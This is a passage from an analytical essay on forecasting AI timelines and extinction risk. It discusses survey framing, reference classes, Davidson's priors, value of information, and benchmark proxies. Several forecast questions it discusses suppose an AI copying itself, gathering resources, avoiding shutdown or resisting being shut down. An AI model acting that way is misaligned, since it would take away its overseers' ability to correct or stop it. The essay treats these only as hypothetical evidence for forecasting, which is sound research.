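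An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that changing the question's format probably had a smaller effect on the people in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views about these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic accepted this but replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the change of format lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of only 10,000, a risk of a few per cent would become one of a few in a million.

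AI Impacts gives other reasons for doubting that AI researchers who answer 5% mean something tiny. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5%, which are even harder to explain as failed attempts to express a tiny probability. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, even though they had probably come across other rare risks to compare it with.

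The point about whole numbers assumes that people have a figure in mind and round it badly. It is weaker if they have no figure and pick one that seems to suit the format. The evidence from people who had thought a lot is better, because it bears on both possibilities. But people who expect a catastrophe may be the ones who choose to think about it, and everyone who had thought a lot still answered in percentages. Giving AI researchers the odds version, with and without the examples, would be a much more direct test.

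### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In November 2025 a different problem came to light in FRI's expert panel, LEAP. FRI had asked what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the AI progress made by then. The first report presented the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves, with the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

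Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The same person can give very different answers to the two questions. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it does not. The average share they should expect is

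0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%,

which is more than twice their probability of rapid progress.

FRI asked this roundabout question because nobody can objectively measure which scenario has occurred. It could therefore never award a prize for the accuracy of a direct probability, but it can count the panel's votes in 2030. One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. By 2 December, FRI had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

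The correction fixed only the description, and some respondents may have misread the question as well. One forecaster on the panel admitted remembering it as the chance that a scenario would receive the most votes. The 23% may therefore combine answers to two or three questions.

Bouchard had also complained that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, which might lead people to expect more. No scenario described a world in which AI hardly improved. The report's author replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that others had criticised the scenario because they thought AI had already reached it. A grant-maker who had recommended funding for FRI argued that the experts' answers showed no sign of a strong framing effect. Bouchard responded that answers to a single version of the question can't show this, because a framing effect is a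 difference between the answers to different versions. The LEAP author said that the panel was running tests to compare versions.

### Three causes and a control question

Answers can shift with the wording for three reasons, and only one of them is a sign of deep uncertainty.

Sometimes the two wordings are about different things. In the LEAP dispute, one was about progress and the other about votes, so different answers would have been correct. The gap between tasks and occupations has the same cause if people take the question about occupations to be about adoption. Researchers can deal with this by rewriting the question, and the confusion is not evidence about how well anyone can forecast AI.

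People may also have a belief but struggle to express it in the response format. Someone who thinks a risk is one in a million may not know how to write that as a percentage. The gap between 17 and 34 years probably comes at least partly from the format, since the same shift appears for other milestones.

Finally, people may have no stable belief. If the respondents are experts who understand the question and the format, this is evidence that they do not know which probability to use, which is part of the definition of deep uncertainty. Inconsistent answers to a single wording are a related sign. For example, Karger and colleagues found that some economists' forecasts for different scenarios could not all be true.

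To help tell these causes apart, researchers can make the same change of wording or format to a control question about a risk that specialists understand well. If the answers to the control question change just as much as the answers about AI, the wording or format is probably the cause. If they hardly change while the answers about AI change a lot, the lack of a stable belief is the more likely explanation.

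On FRI's extinction question, answers given as percentages and as odds differed by a factor of 750,000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people also estimate the risk of dying in a car accident, and the median is 2% in one format and 1 in 500 in the other. These differ by a factor of 10, so if the format has the same effect on the extinction question, a factor of 75,000 remains unexplained. If people instead estimate a much rarer risk, and the medians are 0.1% and 1 in a million, the format accounts for a factor of 1,000 and leaves a factor of only 750 unexplained.

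The choice of control can change the conclusion. Nobody knows whether human extinction from AI belongs with the common risks or the very rare ones, so researchers should use several controls that cover the whole range. They should avoid risks whose figures people have memorised, because people will give the same number in any format. Since a control has a known answer, researchers can also use it to check which format is more accurate, which they can't do with the question about extinction.

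Researchers can use controls for changes of wording too. They could ask one group when machines became able to do every task of a telephone switchboard operator, and another group when that occupation became fully automatable. If the second group gave much later dates, that would suggest people take "occupation" to include something beyond its tasks. The gap in the AI survey would then look more like a difference in meaning.

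After the split-sample test, researchers can show people both wordings and ask them to explain their answers. AI Impacts already does something similar when it develops questions, by having test respondents think aloud. The table shows what to expect from each cause.

| Cause of the shift | Answers to the control question | Reaction to seeing both wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The wordings differ in meaning | Shift, if the same difference in meaning applies | People keep different answers and explain why |
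| People handle the format badly | Shift by a similar amount | People correct one answer and know which one they meant |
| People have no stable belief | Shift little or not at all | People see the conflict but have no firm reason to prefer either answer |

More than one cause can operate at once, and people are good at inventing reasons for answers they have already given. Asking them again a few weeks later, in the other format, would help show whether the answer they settled on was a real belief.

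## When there is no agreed set of comparable past cases

People with no firm belief about an event can still start from its base rate, which is how often it happened in a reference class of similar past cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of base rates in the 1970s, while leading a team writing a school textbook for Israel's education ministry. After a year of work, he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked each member how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the others had needed seven to ten more years. Kahneman's team took eight more years. He calls the close match a fluke, but the two-year estimates were far too low.

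Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the two-year estimate an inside view, because team members had considered only their own plan and progress. An outside view starts from the record of similar projects, and people rarely take it unprompted. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat every problem as unique, so they neglect past statistics and forecast too optimistically.

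Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a three-step procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster finds a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. In Flyvbjerg's data on 172 road projects, one in five went over budget by more than 32%, so a planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending should add 32% to the estimated cost. For rail, the figure was 57%. In 2004, the engineering firm Ove Arup used these figures to check the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million for contingencies and optimism, giving about £320 million. Adding 57% instead gave £400 million.

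The method suits building projects because there are many finished ones and everyone measures their costs in the same way. The causes of overruns also persist, so new projects are likely to overrun too. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate underestimates by people competing for funds, and he found that cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. He warns that comparable cases are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that an outside view may miss an outcome more extreme than any precedent.

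### One event, many classes

Even a tram could fit into more than one class. Flyvbjerg's categories group guided buses on tracks with rail and guided buses on wheels with roads. If someone had classed the Edinburgh tram with roads because it runs along streets, the budget would have been £337 million instead of £400 million.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn described it in the nineteenth century. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of 22-year-old drivers have an accident each year, but only 2% of nurses do. A 22-year-old nurse belongs to both classes, and both figures are correct. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer with records of many young nurses can follow this advice. But every further detail shrinks the class, until it contains only the driver herself,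 and there is no data yet on her coming year. An insurer with no records of young nurses cannot use Reichenbach's rule to choose between the driver's age and her job.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a personal degree of belief can avoid choosing a class, but only by giving up any rule about which degrees of belief are reasonable. Hájek proposes treating probabilities as conditional from the start. The nurse's risk is 8% given her age and 2% given her job, and there may be no unconditional figure for her risk.

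Insurers can tolerate not having an agreed set of comparable past cases because they make thousands of predictions and can compare them with what happens. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (2025) that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. If they are right, these methods cannot settle which past cases to compare with the first arrival of AGI, because it is a single case.

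### Which past events resemble advanced AI?

People who forecast AI's effect on growth compare it with at least two classes of past cases. Many economists treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that can spread through the whole economy (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). They usually compare it with electricity and computers, and on that basis Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth. Other people compare AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Output per person hardly grew for centuries before the industrial revolution, then grew by one or two per cent a year in the leading countries. If AI multiplied today's growth rate by as much, the economy would grow by well over 10% a year.

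The experts on the LEAP panel are split between these classes. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% probability that it would be on the level of electricity, 24% on the level of agriculture and 11% on the level of the rise of humans. SuperDataScience's *Odds of AGI by 2040?* puts the industrial revolution on the same level as agriculture.

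The best-known comparison for the risk of extinction is the arrival of a more capable species, which the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration relied on. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected figures for this reference class and several others. The table shows his weighted averages for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years, if AI resembles the other members of each class.

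| Reference class | Implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more capable species | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. The method of averaging matters too. The figure for a more capable species falls from 6.7% to 0.5% if Freitas-Groff uses a geometric mean, which a few large values affect less. The figure for past inventions depends heavily on a starting assumption, because no invention has caused human extinction. Across all the classes and ways of combining them, he puts the probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

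In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such comparisons. They argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they consider the main sources of uncertainty. This is a good reason not to use the 6.7% as an overall probability of extinction. It is a weaker objection to using the animal cases to estimate only what would happen to people if they could not control a superintelligent AI. Even then, the forecaster has to assume that AI would compete with humans in roughly the way humans competed with other animals.

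### Davidson's calculation

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used reference classes to estimate when AGI will arrive. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort was going into the field and that it had not yet produced AGI. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a certain year.

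His method treats each year of research as a trial that might succeed, with the same unknown chance of success every year. The forecaster starts with an estimate of 1/m for the first trial and lowers it after each failure. How quickly it falls depends on a setting, and with Davidson's preferred value, the estimate for the next trial after n failures is 1/(m + n). If m is 300, the estimate falls from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370 after 70 failed years.

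To find the chance of success within the next k trials, one first multiplies together the chances that each of them fails:

(m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … × (m + n + k − 2)/(m + n + k − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

k/(m + n + k − 1)

Davidson used reference classes to set m. His main class is ambitious technologies that an established research field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. A cautious reading gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years of the field's start, which makes m about 300. An optimistic reading gives it a 50% chance within 50 years, which makes m about 50. He also used famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians have solved about 1 in 170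 a year, and technologies that transformed work and society. He assumed there had been two such technologies.

The table applies his formula to 70 failed years, from 1956 to 2026, and asks about the next ten.

| Basis for the first-year chance | First-year chance (1/m) | Chance of AGI in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals, lowest plausible value | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
| Ambitious research goals, cautious | 1/300 | 2.6% |
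| Famous mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Technologies that transformed society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Ambitious research goals, optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| No reference class | 1/2 | 12.3% |

The last row uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. Davidson rejects it because it implies that AI researchers had a 91% chance of building AGI in their first ten years, and ambitious projects rarely succeed so quickly. He favours 1/300 but considers all his arguments for particular values fairly weak, and thinks people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

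These results illustrate the method and are not current estimates, because by design the method does not account for how capable AI systems have become. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, as the best systems were far from AGI. Now it probably makes them too low. In the spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that, if so, this would happen by 2039. Multiplying these gives roughly 20% by 2039. Davidson's formula with an m of 300 gives 3.4% for the same period. The survey defined AGI somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

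### Years, researchers or computing power

Davidson's result also depends on what counts as a trial. A calendar year is a crude measure of effort because the field has grown, so he also tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. To choose a first-trial chance, he assumed that his estimate of 1 in 300 per year suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. AI research had been growing faster, at about 11% a year.

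At 11% growth, a calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many 1% steps as at 4.3%. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 therefore count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years from then until 2036 count as about 40. The formula gives

40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%,

compared with 4% when Davidson counted calendar years. The extra failures lower the estimate, but the extra chances to succeed raise it by more.

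He also counted each 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop a single AI system as a trial. His figures imply that this amount doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020. It would double another 11 times by 2036 if spending on the largest system reached $100 million, or 21 times if it reached $100 billion. Treating five of these doublings as equivalent to one doubling of total research effort, he got 7% for the lower spending and 13% for the higher. His central estimate with this kind of trial was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to models in which the count starts only when computers became powerful enough to match the brain, which leaves fewer failures to learn from.

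The central estimate for the same event by the same year was therefore 4%, 8% or 15%, depending on the unit. Davidson gave the three units equal weight and eventually settled on 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. People who think AI advances mainly through larger computers have a reason to prefer the highest figure, but counting past cases more carefully would not settle whether that belief about AI progress is right.

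### How far apart the answers have to be

A question about AI shows a sign of deep uncertainty when informed people can defend several reference classes, or sets of comparable past cases, that lead to answers too far apart for the decision at hand. A lack of comparable cases is a poor test because someone can always find a reference class. Classing the Edinburgh tram with roads or with rail changes its budget by £63 million, but a careful council can set aside the larger amount. For the probability of extinction from AI, the answers range from 0.005% to 6.7%. A government might do very little about the risk if it believed the first figure, but make it a national priority if it believed the second.

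How much disagreement is tolerable depends on the decision. Davidson's reference classes imply chances of AGI within ten years that range from 0.3% to 7.8%. Either figure could justify paying a few people to prepare for AGI. But the fair price of an insurance policy that paid out if AGI arrived in that time would be more than 20 times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom.

For a class of past cases to be defensible, there should be some reason, beyond a loose resemblance, to think that the causes at work in them will also operate in the new case. The class should also include failures. Davidson's 11 technologies all succeeded, and a list that included abandoned research programmes would probably give AGI a lower chance. He tried to adjust for this in his cautious estimate, but without data on the failures he had to guess by how much.

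A lack of comparable past cases does not indicate deep uncertainty when a good model makes up for it. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can estimate the frequency of large impacts from the relationship between asteroid size and impact frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as an exception to their doubts about extinction forecasts, because an impact is a purely physical event.

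The sign can also miss deep uncertainty when all the chosen classes share a feature that the new case lacks. Electricity, computers and the internet may give similar forecasts for AI's effect on growth, but all three needed people to use them. If AI can work without people, the agreement between those forecasts is not evidence that they are right.

### Picking a convenient class

Critics of this kind of forecasting call it "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with a more convenient one. If people choose classes to support conclusions they already hold, a wide range of answers may reflect those conclusions more than the question itself. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low probability. By his figures, someone very worried about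 extinction has to rely on the comparison with animals.

That makes the argument clearer but does not settle it, since Freitas-Groff chose the weights for his classes partly by intuition. Analysts can make convenient choices harder by asking people with no stake in the answer to list the classes before anyone calculates a base rate. They can also test their reasoning by applying it to other subjects. Davidson did this with ten transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. He expected fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within ten years, so he concluded that the first-year chance for AGI should be below 1 in 100, which rules out his own optimistic value of 1 in 50. If a wide range remains after such checks, convenience is unlikely to be the main reason.

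### "This time is different"

A second objection is that people have often declared their own time unprecedented and have usually been wrong. Fisher and Severini give the example of the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and inferred a general law of accelerating progress. He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Kahneman and Lovallo found that people exaggerate how unusual their problems are, so an analyst who says that AI has no precedent may be making the same mistake as Kahneman's textbook team.

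The objection relies on its own reference class, predictions that something would change the world. Freitas-Groff estimated how often major inventions, including ones that had seemed potentially transformative beforehand, went on to transform society. His estimates range from 1% to 18%, depending partly on which inventions count as major and what counts as transforming society. These low rates are a good reason to start out sceptical, but they don't provide an agreed number, and 18% is far too high to ignore when the consequences could be so large.

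An analyst should not classify a question as deeply uncertain merely because it feels new. Kahneman's team felt that its textbook project was new, even though one member knew of several similar projects and could recall them when asked. The analyst should first look for comparable cases, then show that the best available reference classes conflict.

### AI questions with usable classes

Many questions about AI pass this test easily. For example, the question of what share of people or companies will use a new technology in five years has comparable past cases in personal computers, the internet and smartphones, which all went through a similar process. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, rising rapidly and then levelling off. Fisher and Severini accept such curves for quantities with a natural maximum, such as the percentage of a population, but not for the whole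 history of technology. The curves can still mislead. In 2005, Theodore Modis, who has fitted them to many kinds of data, estimated that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. An error of 20 percentage points could hurt a company planning its sales, but it is small compared with the thousandfold range for extinction.

Questions about software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into computer systems, have even more past cases. Public databases record thousands of these flaws every year, and security teams track which ones attackers use. A forecaster estimating what share of next year's flaws attackers will exploit can start from the share in recent years. AI could weaken the comparison, because automated search tools may multiply the number of reported flaws without a matching rise in attacks. But new reports arrive every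 day, so the forecaster would notice within months that the old rate no longer applied.

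## When no early observation can settle the question

Someone forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 will not find out within months that they started from the wrong rate, as someone forecasting software flaws would. The best substitute is a near-term proxy, a question that will be settled soon and whose answer should change beliefs about the distant one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls such proxies "elusive" in this field. If informed people cannot find a proxy, their disagreement may last until the event itself, so the lack of one is a sign of deep uncertainty.

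### What a proxy needs

A proxy has to be resolvable, meaning that observers will agree on its answer by a known date. It also has to bear on the distant question, so that a yes would lead to a different forecast than a no.

It takes work to word a question so that it can be resolved. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues defined explosive economic growth by asking whether the world's real output in some year up to 2070 would be more than 15% above the highest level of any earlier year. They compared output with its earlier peak because economies also grow fast when they recover from a recession. They named the World Bank as the source, with a panel of experts to decide if its figures were unavailable.

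A clearly worded question can still be irrelevant. The participants also forecast whether American growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, which anyone will be able to look up. But whichever way that turned out, the median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was 25% among the concerned participants and 0.10% among the sceptics.

The two requirements often conflict. For the concerned group, the question about explosive growth was by far the most informative, but its answer may not come until 2070. The questions that would be answered by 2030 were much less informative.

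Even a well-worded proxy can mean different things to different people. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that only technically meets the criteria. A yes would then change their forecasts by different amounts.

### Calculating what an answer is worth

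Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person can expect the answer to change their belief. In one of their examples, a forecaster sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that, by 2030, an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, the forecaster will move from 20% to 28%. The estimate for the other case follows, because the two possibilities have to average out to the current forecast:

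20% = 35% × 28% + 65% × 15.7%

The forecaster has a 35% chance of raising their forecast by 8 percentage points and a 65% chance of lowering it by 4.3, so the expected change is about zero. Anyone who expects new evidence to raise their forecast on balance should already have raised it. One sceptic in the study estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They concluded from this that the forecast was too low and decided to multiply it by ten.

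The size of the change does not cancel out. Ignoring its direction, the forecaster in the example can expect to move by 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 points. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of distance instead. If p is the current forecast and q is the forecast after the answer, the distance between them is

D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the value of information is

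P(yes) × D after a yes + P(no) × D after a no.

With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.0080 after a yes and 0.0027 after a no, so the question is worth 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to the same person. The question therefore has about 2% of the maximum possible value.

If q equals p in both cases, D is zero and so is the value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data and code, includes the forecasts of a sceptic with the alias Eve. She gave a 15% chance that, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. She put the chance of catastrophe at 3% overall and 3% if both happened, so it had to be 3% if they did not both happen. Such attacks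 would matter a great deal in themselves, but they would not change Eve's forecast for 2100.

A person with a very low forecast can expect only small changes. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later move above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Comparing each question with the oracle allows for this, since the oracle is also worth less to someone who is nearly certain.

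### Have people looked hard enough?

A set of uninformative questions may only show that nobody has thought of the right one. In a study published in August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each named plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and the researchers turned these into 75 resolvable questions. Eight highly accurate forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own estimate of the risk.

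Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Almost half of the platforms' AI questions were about faster progress, and only 7% were about harm from AI, a topic that both experts and superforecasters found informative. So an analyst who searched only the platforms would have wrongly concluded that early observations couldn't help, or at least underestimated how much they could. But even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, had only 6.3% of the maximum value. These figures are rough because they come from only eight forecasters.

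People may also agree that an event matters but disagree about whether it would raise or lower the risk. Experts in the same study thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems seriously restricted people's lives by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. A reader objected that such a shock could reduce the risk by making governments take it seriously. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration had reasoned in much this way about deadly incidents of increasing size, and their median estimate of catastrophe was 17% if such incidents occurred and 23% if they did not. The two kinds of event differ, and only four to six experts answered each question in the interview study, so these results may not be contradictory. But the event could not settle a dispute until people agreed on the direction of its effect.

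A question can lack a proxy without being deeply uncertain if people have another way to find a probability, as they do for the throw of a fair die. The lack of a proxy is the strongest sign of deep uncertainty when there is also no trusted model and no agreed set of past cases.

### Evidence that moves everyone and settles nothing

A proxy can be informative to both sides of a dispute and still leave them as far apart as before. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant was at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%. Suppose both accept that a certain test result is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Bayes' rule says that each should multiply their odds by three:

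- **Concerned:** 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of about 43%.
- **Sceptic:** 0.0012 × 3 = 0.0036, which is a probability of about 0.36%.

Both people responded correctly to the result, but the concerned person's odds are still about 208 times the sceptic's, because the result multiplied both by three. The gap between their probabilities, in percentage points, has more than doubled.

Beliefs can still merge if such evidence keeps arriving. The table shows what happens if each new result is three times as likely in the dangerous world, even after taking the earlier results into account.

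| Results so far | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.36% | 42.5 |
| 3 | 87% | 3.1% | 84.0 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 47% | 52.8 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 98.6% | 1.4 |

The ratio of their odds is about 208 in every row. The gap between their probabilities first grows much wider, then closes only because both are approaching 100%. Reassuring evidence closes the gap faster here. Four results that are each three times as likely in the safe world would lower the concerned person's probability to 0.3%, which is close enough to the sceptic's figure for many decisions.

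Forecasters need questions about different things, because ten reports of the same experiment would not count as ten results. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions that together give early signs of which future is emerging. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the best single indicators for 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap. They did not ask how participants would respond if several surprising events all happened, so their finding does not show how much of the gap a cluster could close.

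### Merging through opposed predictions

A single observation can bring people's estimates close together if they made different predictions about it but agree on what each outcome would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction would be about 90% likely if AI caused explosive growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. If it happens, both raise their estimates of extinction to 90%. If it doesn't, Alice lowers hers to about 0.1% and Bob lowers his to about 0.7%.

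This is consistent with the rule about odds, because Alice and Bob multiply by different numbers. Alice had thought explosive growth almost impossible in a world that avoids extinction, so seeing it multiplies her odds by about 890. Bob had thought it fairly possible in such a world, so seeing it multiplies his by only 13.5.

Opposed predictions can't help settle a dispute if neither side thinks the outcome bears on it. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that governments would require testing of AI models before release, and the median sceptic gave 10%. The outcome will show who was right about regulation, but for the median person in each group it had no value as evidence about catastrophe.

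A question that came closer to meeting both conditions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics thought this very unlikely, with a median probability of 1%, while the concerned group's median was 25%. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's estimate would stay near 25%. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe would still be about 33 times the sceptics'.

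### A pilot on automated AI research

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey it had run with FRI to find out which test results would change people's forecasts. Eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, first with no assumptions and then assuming that AI had reached certain levels in research.

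The survey defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines larger computers with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The answer would be yes if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Even this near-term question was hard to write in a way that could be resolved, because someone has to judge when two very different models perform equally well. The survey left that judgment to a hypothetical panel of experts.

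With no assumptions, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The groups then considered three possible developments:

- **Month-long projects:** AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap almost vanished.
- **Day-long tasks:** AI exceeds human scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Neither group found this very informative, since many participants already expected it by 2027.
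- **Expert consensus:** a panel agrees that AI can replace human researchers. The experts then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

The result on month-long projects is an example of a good proxy. It raised the superforecasters' odds by a factor of about 2.5 and hardly changed the experts', so the two groups ended up with similar odds.

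The experts and superforecasters disagreed, however, about the effects on society. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they assumed that progress was three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, and the gap remained. This resembles the example of the test result that triples everyone's odds.

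The written explanations suggest why. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects. Measuring AI's research ability would not settle that disagreement. The survey was very small, and METR warns that some medians are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the survey is better evidence of where the groups disagree than of how much.

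### A year of benchmarks

Results can also fail to show which of several rival views is right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast AI developments for 2025. They forecast scores on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in machine-learning research, programming, cybersecurity, computer use and mathematics. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

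People who expected such machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on these questions, and people who expected them later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference was tiny. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time.

The groups had made somewhat different predictions. People with earlier dates tended to expect higher benchmark scores, for example in mathematics. But a late date does not require slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. One important difference is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards machines that can do everything. Someone who shares Erdil's view could see scores rise quickly and still keep the same date.

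The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that the two groups performed similarly. It notes that it would be naive to conclude that the forecasters' median date of 2030 is on track because the forecasters as a whole were about right on benchmarks. People with later dates did at least as well, so the same reasoning would support those dates too.

A different group of respondents might have given a clearer result. Ninety per cent of this group expected these machines by 2040, so few thought they were many decades away. The comparison also used only five benchmarks, and according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 separate questions to distinguish a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. Hundreds of forecasters do not fully solve this problem, because a surprise on one benchmark affects everyone who took the same side.

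### Benchmarks that run out too early

A benchmark stops being informative once everyone expects AI to pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a high score is 95% likely if AI will soon automate research and 90% likely if it will not. Someone who gives automation a 20% chance would raise that estimate only to about 21% after a high score. A low score would reduce it to 11%, but few people expect one.

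RE-Bench reached this stage quickly. On its scale, 0 is the performance of the code the AI starts with, and 1 is the level of human experts. The best AI score was 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later. The benchmark also leaves out much of what people disagree about. Epoch AI notes that its tasks give clear feedback and rarely involve several jobs at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

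Forecasters then have to estimate how far a perfect benchmark score is from useful work. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* does this explicitly in one of its two methods for predicting when an AI will be able to do any programming task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. It first forecasts when AI will have nearly perfect scores on RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to get from there to real-world tasks. Two people can agree on when AI will reach those scores but disagree by decades on when it will handle real-world tasks, and further RE-Bench results can't settle that disagreement.

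A ceiling also hides differences between AI systems. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and separate analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of them are flawed, so a slightly better model and a vastly better one may get almost the same score near the top of the scale. The METR pilot suggests using longer tasks, since month-long projects were informative where day-long ones were not. But such tests take longer to run, and AI may master them before researchers agree on what counts as success.

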